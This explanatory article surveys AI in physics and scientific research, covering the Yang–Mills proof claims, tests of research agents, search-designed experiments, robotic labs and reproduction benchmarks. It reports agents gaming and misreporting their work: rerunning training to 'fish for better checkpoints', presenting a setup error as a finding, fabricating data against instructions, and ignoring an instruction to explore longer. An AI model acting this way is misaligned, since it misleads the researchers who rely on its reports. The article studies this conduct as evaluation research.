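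Woit calls the result a modest advance that does not yet make practical calculations possible. He argues that researchers had largely abandoned this approach as unpromising, so using AI to push it further is unlikely to produce interesting results. AI could improve the approach's prospects if they gave up because the mathematics was too laborious, but not if the approach itself was a dead end. Woit adds that, as far as he knows, Craig had never worked on grid methods before. AI seems to have supplied expertise that would normally take years to acquire or require a collaborator.

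The other result was much more prominent. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the first Yang–Mills theory in 1954, and theories of this type now describe every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists study them using approximations and simulations, which agree well with experiment. But as von Hippel explains in *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), nobody had proved that the exact theory makes mathematical sense. Such a proof is the first part of a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem. The second part is to show that the theory's massless gluons always combine into particles with mass.

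In late October OpenAI announced that its models had solved the first part for four dimensions, three of space and one of time. It said little about how they did it and did not publish the proof at once. It first approached David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for work on these theories, and Gross formed a committee of five physicists to check the proof.

The proof was written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, so the committee concentrated on what the computer could not check. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the definitions in the code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. In a later statement, Douglas and colleagues reported that OpenAI's test theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory was really Yang–Mills.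 The proof passed the stronger tests they wrote. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof.

Many physicists reacted coolly. Von Hippel saw some shrug, since nobody had seriously doubted a theory that works so well in practice. Woit called the announcement a publicity stunt. OpenAI had also claimed to have constructed a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces other than gravity. A critic quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) calls that description fraudulent because the construction has no Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model. This objection does not affect the Yang–Mills proof. The committee released the rest of OpenAI's material on 25 November, marked as unassessed.

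Von Hippel thinks physicists' indifference to rigorous proofs is out of date. Physicists learned not to wait for them because mathematicians took so long to produce them, but AI has made mathematics fast. Once a theory has precise axioms, AI may be able to prove many other things about it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes for Quantum Field Theory, Partially Solving Yang-Mills Millennium Problem* (2026) reports that recent breakthroughs have revived a dormant area of mathematical physics. The Yang-Mills proof has not yet given experimenters anything new to measure.

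### Why mathematics moved first

AI has achieved more in mathematics. In September, 10,000 agents running an unreleased model showed that the equations of fluid flow can break down, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the work drew on outside mathematicians' unpublished research. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

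AI made progress in mathematics before physics mainly because a computer can check a proof. Checking helps people decide whether to believe a finished result, but von Hippel argues that it matters even more in training. A model improves by attempting a huge number of problems and getting feedback on which attempts succeeded. Lean can check proofs automatically, whereas in most of physics a person would have to check each attempt.

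No program can check a theory of nature in this way, because whether the theory is true depends on what nature does. For example, the proof about fluids establishes that the equations can break down, but The New York Times reports that mathematicians and physicists don't expect real water to explode. The equations only approximate how water behaves, and no proof about them can show where the approximation fails.

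Even in mathematics, a computer check does not fully verify a result. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that readers need to run further tests on AI-written Lean code before they rely on it. Nobody had yet run these tests systematically in many cases, including the hundreds of papers that OpenAI released in October. The Yang–Mills committee ran into a related problem when a valid proof established slightly less than OpenAI had announced.

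The successes in physics were also mostly on problems where someone could test the answer. Guevara and colleagues could compare their formula with a standard method, Dixon had a way to validate the nine-loop amplitude, and Parisi and Zamponi knew what their proof had to show. Schwartz had only partial checks and went through every step himself. He also used the oldest Claude model of the group, so weaker checks may not be the only reason he had to do so much.

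### Physicists' reports of everyday use

Most use of AI in physics never makes the news. Kagan-Kans reports that Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, has credited Claude Opus in recent papers. Juan Maldacena, another leading theorist, uses OpenAI's models for calculations and literature searches, and says physicists increasingly find AI helpful with calculations that used to be too long. Another physicist found that Opus 5.5 could reproduce the core of his doctoral thesis in ten hours, work that had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculations by hand.

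AI can also find old mistakes. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin wrote one of the TheoPhysEval answers that turned out to be subtly wrong. He now gives GPT-6 Astra one of his old papers each day and gets comments on nearly all of them. He does not say how many of these comments point to serious errors. If even a small share do, checking published papers could be one of the more valuable uses of AI, since later work builds on them.

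Schwartz said in early 2026 that he was using language models for all of his research, usually on four or five projects at once. He was trying more ambitious problems and most of them failed, so he was not publishing a paper every two weeks. Physicists may therefore use the time saved on calculation to try harder problems instead of publishing more papers. According to von Hippel, Claude helped Zihan Zhou and Nima Arkani-Hamed find a general formula for a geometric object connected with water waves, and Zhou presented the formula at a conference in 2026.

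These reports come from people who chose to use AI and talk about it, and several of them have ties to AI companies. Karch gets a free ChatGPT subscription from OpenAI, and Craig was working there. This does not make their results wrong, but physicists who tried AI without success have less reason to write about it. Woit, who mentions no such tie, wrote in September that there were more preprints in high-energy theory but that he had heard of few significant new results.

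### Quantum gravity and a forecast for 2027

Physicists disagree about how far this progress will go. Schwartz judged that models could handle the first year of graduate school, which is mostly coursework, by August 2025, and second-year projects by December 2025. They should reach the level of a finished PhD or a postdoc around March 2027, according to what he calls blunt extrapolation. He expects advances in theoretical physics on a scale that is hard to imagine.

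Two points are very little to extrapolate from, but later results give the forecast some support. In December 2025 Claude needed an expert to find the central error in a student-level project. By September 2026 it could carry out a known method at the edge of a research field with hardly any guidance. Schwartz thinks research taste is what the models lack, and none of these results tested it much. The closest test was Claude's choice of the nine-loop problem, but it chose from a short list that von Hippel had written, and the employees had asked only which problem it could solve.

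Von Hippel doubts that greater skill alone would settle quantum gravity. He thinks any problem that better programming or expertise from another field could solve is probably now within reach of AI. But each approach to quantum gravity has consequences that some physicists find unacceptable, and physicists disagree about which consequences to accept. He suggests that if AI settled this disagreement, it would do so by persuading people.

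After the Yang–Mills announcement, von Hippel was more hopeful about the mathematical disputes over quantum gravity, which AI might be able to settle if someone gave the theories precise axioms. Supporters of loop quantum gravity, which builds space out of discrete pieces, believe it can describe a world like ours, while critics think it would produce a crumpled space and time instead. String theorists and their critics disagree about whether the different versions of string theory are all parts of a single theory. AI companies may never pay to work on these questions, because they choose problems partly for publicity. A proof could also rule out a theory that contradicts itself or cannot produce a world like ours, but physicists would still need experiments to choose among the remaining theories.

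## Can AI systems choose a question and carry a research project through?

In all of those physics results, people chose the problem or at least drew up the shortlist. The most informative tests of whether AI agents could work without people come from machine learning, where agents need no laboratory. The best agent in that field now designs experiments more efficiently than specialists when the goal is to improve a predefined score. But when agents also had to decide what evidence would answer a question, specialists firmly rejected the results. Almost nobody has tested whether agents can choose a worthwhile question.

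### Judging research without an answer key

Grading a research paper requires deciding whether its claim is true, new and important, and for most questions only a handful of people can do that well.

Some developers have relied on peer review to judge their systems' research. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tested its reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees assess the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

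An acceptance is even harder to interpret because AI-written papers are cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes. If each paper has a one-in-ten chance of acceptance and the developer submits twenty, the chance that at least one is accepted is 88%. Someone who hears only about the success can't tell whether the system succeeds one time in ten or nearly every time.

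Sakana AI, whose system The AI Scientist featured in *Nature* in March 2026, did disclose how many papers it submitted. It sent three to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, another large conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. One success in three is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 90%, and workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference. Another company, Intology, reports that its system Zochi got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. People helped prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

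### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues wanted judges who knew the subject better than a conference reviewer would. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public and asked the paper's own authors to grade the agent's work. The agent could not look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

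They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about building a detector that warns when new data differ from the data seen by a model that makes predictions from tables. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. For each question it had six days, $3,000 for running the model, additional computing credit, and full access to the web. They worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

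The authors gave the personas paper a 2 (reject) and the detector paper a 1 (strong reject) on the conference's six-point scale. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, called its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

The agents did all the engineering without help. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their opening hypotheses also resembled the authors' own early ideas. But they tested those hypotheses on small datasets that were artificial or picked by hand, and took a failed test as proof that the idea was wrong. The agent working on the detector had discarded all six approaches it considered after fourteen hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to poor judgment about what publishable research requires.

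Criticism didn't help much. A separate copy of the model reviewed each draft as a conference referee would, and in fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which Kirgis and colleagues describe as a failure of creative problem-solving. The harness also allowed the agents to start again with a fresh approach, but neither did. They did have to submit a paper, though, and were not allowed to report that they had nothing.

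One of the other two failures was poor resource management. The agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could check it at any time. The other was drift from their instructions. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, and both papers exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them unread.

### How far to trust two rejections

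Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. But the AI referees, which had no rival paper to defend, also kept rejecting the drafts. The original authors had months, and there was no human comparison, so nobody knows how a competent outsider would have scored after six days.

The organisers' own views are another possible source of bias. In their essay on the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for thinking AI is unlikely to improve itself explosively soon. They published the expert reviews, though, and would like people who disagree with them to join the core team in future.

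A reader of the essay objected that budgeting time and deciding when work is good enough may depend more on the harness than on the model. Kirgis and colleagues had partly tested this by repeating the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The experiments were again too small, and the paper again contributed nothing new. The agent also budgeted badly, but in the opposite direction, spending its $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It did find a real dataset, which the earlier agents had hardly done. So the failures don't come from one faulty harness, but a harness built for long projects might still prevent some of them. Both models have also since had several successors.

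### Experiments with a score to aim at

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) reached a much more favourable result by testing a narrower skill. They divide research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and they measure only the last two. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second agent, always Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The first model then decides what to try next. Because every model is paired with the same programmer, none can score well just by being good at programming.

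All eight tasks come from AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each run gets 40 hours of computing on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, to do the same tasks with the same programmer. They used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

The main measure is a ratio of computing time. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a certain score and the model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary. The method disadvantages the models by comparing their typical run with the best human attempt. It also disadvantages the experts, who were not allowed to use AI to design experiments, though many of them presumably would at work.

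A multiplier of 2.3 measures how soon the model reached a given score, not how good its results were. Since December 2025 this efficiency has doubled about every three months, whereas the quality of the final result has doubled only about every fourteen and a half months, with no sign of acceleration. Which trend matters more depends on whether a laboratory is short of computing time or of good ideas.

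In these tasks, the model is also given the problem, and after each experiment that produces a solution it sees a score that closely predicts its final mark. Real research rarely provides such a score, so Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks the drop is not statistically significant, and it exaggerates the models' disadvantage because the experts had seen the scores. Still, one would expect a drop if much of the skill lies in raising a visible score.

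Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model compare 540 of the AI-designed solutions with the published literature, and it found none with an entirely new component. The human experts' solutions contained no inventions either. Most solutions from the experts and the better AI runs combined known methods. The tasks evidently reward combining known methods well, so they provide little evidence about whether AI systems or human experts would be better at inventing something.

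### Inventing a method, and an ordinary job

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI built so that recombining old methods should not be enough. Epoch AI asked two agents to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. The target was to match the improvement from a technique in a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved none of the gain.

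Both agents reported more than they had found. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Kirgis and colleagues had looked for such behaviour and found no significant case of it. The results probably differ because Epoch's agents had to beat a score, which luck can improve, while the agents Kirgis and colleagues studied had to satisfy a referee.

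Newer models had probably been trained on the human paper, but they still failed to match it. Fable 5.1 started implementing the right method but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Success here required both having the idea and judging when to ignore a bad early result.

Epoch has also tried to automate its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* an October round that tested six models on eleven tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders applied the standards Epoch uses for its staff, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

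Agents did better at coding and data analysis than at anything requiring judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

Epoch ran its tests again in November on six models, two of them newly released. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, well above the best score in October, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. Even a score of 82% can leave people a lot of work, because they have to find the faulty 18%.

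### Different definitions of success

These results differ partly because the models do, but Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 4.8, the model behind both rejected papers. Its multiplier was 0.84, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78, so it roughly matched the best expert attempts at one kind of research task while falling far below the standard at another.

| Test | What counted as success | Best result |
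|---|---|---|
| TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn) | Reaching an expert's score with less computing | 2.3 times the expert's efficiency |
| Epoch's invention test (Owen and Bye) | Matching the gain from a new human method | 15% of the gain |
| Epoch's own work (Hong) | Meeting every standard set for an employee | 82% on average, no task passed |
| Shadow evaluations (Kirgis and colleagues) | A paper that the question's own experts would accept | 2 out of 6 |
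| The AI Scientist | Acceptance by blind workshop reviewers | One paper of three |

The workshop paper's acceptance is consistent with the rejections because the two sets of judges applied different standards. A workshop reviewer with a few hours and no stake in the question may accept a tidy paper that a specialist would find empty. The table also doesn't measure how close AI systems are to fully automating research, since a paper that scores 2 out of 6 is not a third of the way to a good one.

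Across the tests, agents have trouble deciding what a result means. The strongest human experts in TasteVal began by measuring how much scores varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. The agents in the shadow evaluations gave up ideas because of tests too small to be conclusive, and GPT-6 Astra mistook its own setup error for a discovery. Such mistakes do fairly little harm on TasteVal, because many of them show up in the next score. An open-ended project has no such automatic check, and the agent builds the rest of its work on the mistake.

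### Whether research taste is different

Physicists including Matthew Schwartz and the organisers of TheoPhysEval have also found that AI systems lack research taste. The logs from machine learning show more specifically that when agents change direction, which they often do too soon, they move to smaller and safer claims. Africa noticed that the personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

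AI systems may eventually develop taste, since people who work with them have underestimated them before. Before the shadow evaluations, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve, but that did not happen. In February 2026 an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own tasks, and AI failed all of them. By October Epoch had removed simple chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. These cases are weaker evidence about when AI systems might develop taste than about whether they can, because the skills AI systems acquired first were the easiest to check.

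Whether developers can train taste depends on where the feedback comes from, and one source is the outcomes of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. A researcher who can foresee an experiment's outcome doesn't need to use computing time to run it. The best models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between repeating the previous score as a guess and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it around October 2030. Every such prediction has a right answer, so a developer could train models on millions of them.

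Some of what looks like taste may also be habit. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it began to write down numerical predictions in advance and to state what result would make it stop. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, although the interval includes no improvement. But good habits can be hard to instil. When Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to explore for longer, the agents acknowledged the rule but did not follow it.

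Feedback on the choice of a question is much slower, since it can take years to learn whether a line of research was worth starting. Developers can use experts' opinions instead. Anthropic has built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the test's answers 77% of the time. Training on such preferences could stop an agent from proposing research that everybody in the field finds dull. It could also teach the agent to share the field's blind spots, since training would penalize it for proposing questions that most experts wrongly dismiss.

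AI referees might supply the feedback more cheaply. They were right to reject the two shadow papers, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable referee could lead to rapid improvement in training. But the referees saw no good papers in that study, so they may simply reject everything. One of the outside review tools did recommend accepting early drafts, and the agents relied too heavily on its verdict.

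AI agents might also need less taste if they are cheap. At the prices in TasteVal, a laboratory could pay for about 32 AI runs for the cost of one expert run and keep the best. This works when a program can rank the results. In theoretical physics, a program can check many of the calculations but cannot determine which of 32 papers was worth writing, so a physicist would have to read them.

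## How much experimental work can AI systems do?

Most experiments in physics need apparatus, unlike experiments in machine learning. Someone has to design it, run it and analyse the data. Building the apparatus or recording enough events usually takes a long time, and AI has hardly changed that. AI has done best at design, where search programs have found optical layouts that physicists had missed. Robots can run some chemistry experiments around the clock if people are on call. Language models did badly when researchers asked them to reproduce published analyses, but those tests used models that are now old.

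### Designing experiments by search

In late 2013 Mario Krenn, then a student in Vienna, wanted to entangle three photons in a new way. Each photon would have three possible states, and all three photons would always turn out to be in the same one. The group spent weeks sketching setups on blackboards and calculating whether they would work, according to Live Science's *AI designs quantum physics experiments beyond what any human has conceived*. They found nothing suitable, so Krenn described the available parts mathematically and had a program search for combinations. Writing the program took a few hours, according to the University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, and by the next morning it had produced a proposal.

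Krenn later applied the same idea to the detection of gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time. LIGO, a pair of American observatories, detects them by bouncing laser light along two four-kilometre arms. A passing wave changes the arms' relative length by less than the width of a proton. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari calculated in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023) that one laser, two detectors and four mirrors or beam splitters allow 3,000 different layouts. Ten such elements allow more than 100 million, and each layout has its own distances, reflectivities and other numbers to adjust.

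Nobody could check those layouts one at a time, so the team simulated a grid in which each cell has a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. Making a mirror perfectly transparent is the same as removing it. Choosing a layout then means adjusting a few hundred numbers, which a program can improve gradually through small changes that raise the sensitivity. Because a single search often gets stuck on a mediocre design, the team ran a thousand at once from different starting points, while another program deleted parts that contributed nothing.

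After about 1.5 million processor-hours, the team had 50 designs that were more sensitive in simulation than Voyager, a proposed upgrade of LIGO. The best were between 2.2 and 5.3 times as sensitive, depending on the type of signal. They had also optimised Voyager's own settings before comparing, so the improvement came from the new layouts.

One AI-designed layout for LIGO puts an extra three-kilometre ring between the arms and the detector. Rana Adhikari's team needed months to understand it, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. The ring probably uses a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari estimates that it would have made LIGO 10 to 15% more sensitive from the start.

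The new gravitational-wave detectors exist only in simulation. Physicists have built some of the smaller optical experiments, but it is hard to find out how many. Krenn and Champion (2026) say "numerous" in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, while Armezzani, Jaouni and colleagues (2026) say "several" in *esQueranto*, a paper from Krenn's own group, and cite two. The best-known one entangles two photons that have never interacted. Anton Zeilinger and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 1993. When Krenn's student Sören Arlt ran a search for the best method, he got a simpler setup that looked nothing like Zeilinger's, and Krenn was convinced it was wrong. A team in Nanjing built a working version in December 2024.

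These programs are not language models, and their task is well-defined. People choose the parts and the goal, and they write the simulator that scores each design. Armezzani and colleagues argue that the simulator matters as much as the search method, because a program cannot use a physical effect that the simulator leaves out. Their simulator combines two branches of optics that earlier software mostly treated separately. Once they had built it, one search took 19 seconds on a single chip. The resulting design puts eight photons into an entangled state, but only in about 5% of attempts, so a laboratory would have to repeat the experiment many times.

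### Laboratories that run themselves

A self-driving laboratory combines robots with software that uses each result to choose the next experiment. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic compounds, including possible battery materials. *Artificial intelligence-driven autonomous laboratory for accelerating chemical discovery* describes how the lab works. The software picks a target compound using physical calculations, and a machine learning model proposes a recipe. Robots mix the powders and heat them in a furnace. They then take an X-ray pattern of the product, and another model uses it to identify the compounds present. If the recipe has failed, the software proposes a better one and the robots try that.

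Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that the A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But when a rack jams or a sample spills, everything stops until a graduate student, alerted to the problem, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix it remotely. People also decide what to investigate.

In November 2023 the A-Lab's team reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Other researchers doubted that the materials were new and that the laboratory had identified them correctly. Crystals scatter X-rays in a pattern of peaks, and compounds with similar arrangements of atoms can have nearly the same pattern. Software with access to only part of the literature can therefore mistake a known compound for a new one.

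Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later re-examined the X-ray patterns by hand. Their *Author Correction* in *Nature* confirms 36 of the 40 reported successes and calls the other four inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They say they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

Making 36 of the intended compounds is still a good result for a robotic lab. But the claim of discovery, which depended on interpreting the X-ray patterns and knowing what chemists had already made, failed. The agents in the machine learning tests had also misinterpreted their results. The A-Lab made its materials in days, but the dispute over them took about two years to settle.

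Robots have since become good at some routine chemistry. In *A mobile robotic process chemist*, Brass, Veeramani and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that moves between a reactor and an instrument that analyses the product, and cleans the reactor between runs. Its yields and purity match a human chemist's. They project that with several reactors it could do twelve times as many reactions in a week as a human chemist. Working day and night instead of forty hours a week would account for a factor of about four, and the extra reactors presumably for the rest. NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (June 2026) describes a laboratory that searches hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions by itself.

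Language models are less reliable when they have to control the equipment. AutoLabs uses agents to turn a chemist's plain-language request into instructions for a robot. According to the trade magazine R&D World, its final version loaded the instructions correctly for four of five test experiments, but the robot fully carried out only two.

Most of these laboratories do chemistry or materials science, where a robot can repeat the same few operations on small samples in standard containers. A physics experiment is often the only one of its kind, so there is less to gain from teaching a robot to run it. AI can still help with parts of an experiment. Leong (2026), in *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined*, reports that researchers at Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory, are using AI to make adjustments.

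### Reproducing published results

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce the numerical results of 30 physics papers. The agents had to read each paper, write the code from scratch and run it. Physicists at Peking University had already reproduced every paper, so they knew it was possible. The papers report simulations and other computations, so the test covers the computing that accompanies an experiment but not the work of operating the apparatus.

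Each agent tried every task three times. Accurate data counted for 60% of the overall score and correct code for 30%. Understanding the method and delivering all the required files counted for 5% each.

| Model and harness | Understanding the method | Correct code | Accurate data | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 78% | 43% | 21% | 34% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 72% | 36% | 16% | 29% |
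| Kimi K2.5 in OpenCode | 62% | 22% | 11% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 in OpenCode | 63% | 19% | 9% | 19% |
| Minimax 2.7 in OpenCode | 56% | 16% | 10% | 18% |
| GLM-5 in OpenCode | 51% | 19% | 11% | 18% |

To count as reproducing a paper, an agent had to score above 90% on all four measures. None managed this on any task.

Many of the errors were small. In one task, a missing factor of *i*, the square root of −1, turned a whole array of results into error values. In another, an agent did not reorder the data before a Fourier transform. This shifted a simulated laser pulse so far in time that the part the agent had to plot was almost empty. In such cases the code ran without an error message, and agents rarely tested it on a simple example with a known answer.

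Agents also replaced hard methods with easier ones. In a calculation of nuclear structure, one agent used a fixed field when it should have solved equations in which the particles help create the field they move in. It got the size and total energy of the nucleus roughly right, but its energies for individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the test allowed an error of half a million. Another agent misread an older paper on the strong force, taking the symbol *k* for a parameter in modern simulation software when it stood for the tension that holds quarks together.

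Some agents made up their data. One agent wrote most of a simulation but drew the graphs from simple decay formulas with constants it had chosen in advance, which the instructions forbade. Qiu and colleagues found that agents tended to make up data after their code had crashed or run too slowly, and they suspect that the agents gradually lose track of their instructions during long tasks.

Bad marking probably doesn't explain the result. An AI agent did the marking, and automatic graders had rejected many correct answers on earlier physics benchmarks. But this agent had the experts' data and detailed scoring rules, and the errors above are real.

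Astrophysics should be easier for agents, because most of its daily work is already done on computers. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan et al., 2025) divided 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks and removed the answers from the text. The easiest tasks, such as counting the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, would take an expert a few minutes. The hardest, such as rebuilding a program that calculates the gravitational forces in a simulated universe, would take weeks. The best of seven models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, averaged 22%.

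Models did much better when Ye and colleagues counted only the best of each model's three attempts. The models could evidently do many of the tasks, but not reliably. Most agents also stopped well before the six-hour limit because they concluded that they had finished or that the problem was insurmountable.

Both sets of scores probably understate what agents can do now. GPT-5.3-Codex came several releases before GPT-6 Astra, which scored almost perfectly on TheoPhysEval, where many problems also involve reconstructing a method from a paper. But neither PRBench nor ReplicationBench tests an agent's ability to run an instrument and decide whether an odd reading is a discovery or a fault.

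More specialised AI already does useful analysis. Quanta Magazine describes a machine learning model that produced a formula for the density of dark matter clumps. The formula fits the data better than the one people had devised, though it comes without an explanation. Krenn and Champion mention programs that can use the gravitational waves from two approaching neutron stars to predict where in the sky they will merge. These predictions must be fast, because a telescope can see the merger itself only if astronomers know where to point it in time.

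### Waiting for enough data

Some delays come from nature. The spacecraft Gaia measured the distances to stars by how much they appear to shift as the Earth goes round the Sun. It had to observe for at least a year to see the full shift, and for longer to separate that shift from the stars' own motion. Gaia observed from 2014 to early 2025. An AI system could have analysed the observations faster, but it would still have had to wait for the Earth to complete its orbit.

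Collider experiments take time because interesting events are rare. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in July 2012, after about a decade of construction and a little over two years of high-energy collisions. When random variation limits a measurement, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of events, so halving it takes four times as much data. If a better analysis reaches the same precision with half the events, the experiment can collect its data in half the time.

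A more sensitive instrument can save even more time. A gravitational-wave detector that can pick up a signal from twice as far away covers eight times the volume of space, and should record about eight times as many events if the sources are evenly spread. Krenn and colleagues' best design for observing what happens just after two neutron stars merge is on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager. They calculate that it could detect such signals up to 68.7 times as often, which is close to 4.1 cubed. By the same rule, the 10 to 15% improvement that Adhikari describes would have given LIGO a third to a half more detections. AI may therefore shorten the wait more by designing instruments than by analysing their data, as long as someone builds the instruments.

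### Money, permission and clinical trials

Building an instrument can take longer than using it. Construction of LIGO began in 1994, and it detected its first gravitational wave in 2015, after a four-year shutdown for improvements. Better simulation could save some of this time. *Graph Neural Networks for Interferometer Simulations* (2025) explains that designers need thousands of computationally demanding simulations to find a detector design that will still work if its parts are slightly imperfect, and proposes using neural networks for these simulations.

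But much of the delay comes from raising money and reaching agreement. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicists were still discussing the design and location of the next generation of detectors in July 2026. It proposes using AI to choose the length and direction of a detector's arms and then its internal settings, and tries this on fictional detectors at two sites. A better plan might persuade funders sooner or cost less to build. Krenn and colleagues say most of their designs would fit into LIGO's existing sites without new kilometre-long vacuum tubes, which should make them easier to fund than a new observatory.

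Medicine has some of the clearest examples of AI speeding up one step of a slow process. AlphaFold can save a lot of laboratory work by predicting a protein's shape, which helps chemists design a drug that fits the protein. But they can't learn from the shape whether the drug is poisonous, or whether blocking that protein will help a patient. That requires tests in animals and then in people, and AlphaFold has not shortened those tests.

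AI-designed drugs have to pass the same tests as other drugs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target protein for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a drug called rentosertib that acts on that protein. The company went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months. In June 2025, more than four years later, it published the results of the first trial to look for a benefit in patients. That trial had only 71 patients, so larger trials are needed to show how well the drug works.

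The patients in that trial took the drug or a placebo for just twelve weeks, so most of the four years must have gone on other things, such as animal studies, safety tests in volunteers, getting permissions and finding patients. Regulators could speed up some of these steps, and more money would allow a company to recruit patients at more hospitals at once. AI could help find suitable patients or prepare the paperwork. But pulmonary fibrosis gets worse over years, so researchers have to follow patients for years to learn whether a drug helps them live longer.

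## Does the same research effort buy less progress than it used to?

To find out whether research is getting less productive, one has to compare effort with progress over decades. Long trials and expensive instruments make research slow, but they don't show that its productivity is falling. Economists who have compared the two find that a given percentage improvement in computer chips, most crops or the economy as a whole takes several times as many researchers as it once did. Productivity seems to have fallen in most of these cases, though the size of the fall depends on how progress is measured. For chips, the choice of measure also affects whether productivity fell or rose. The evidence that scientific papers have become less original is weaker.

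### Growth per researcher

The best-known evidence comes from a 2017 paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (revised version published in the *American Economic Review*, 2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. If a thousand researchers raise crop yields by 2% a year, and it later takes two thousand to get the same 2%, research productivity has halved.

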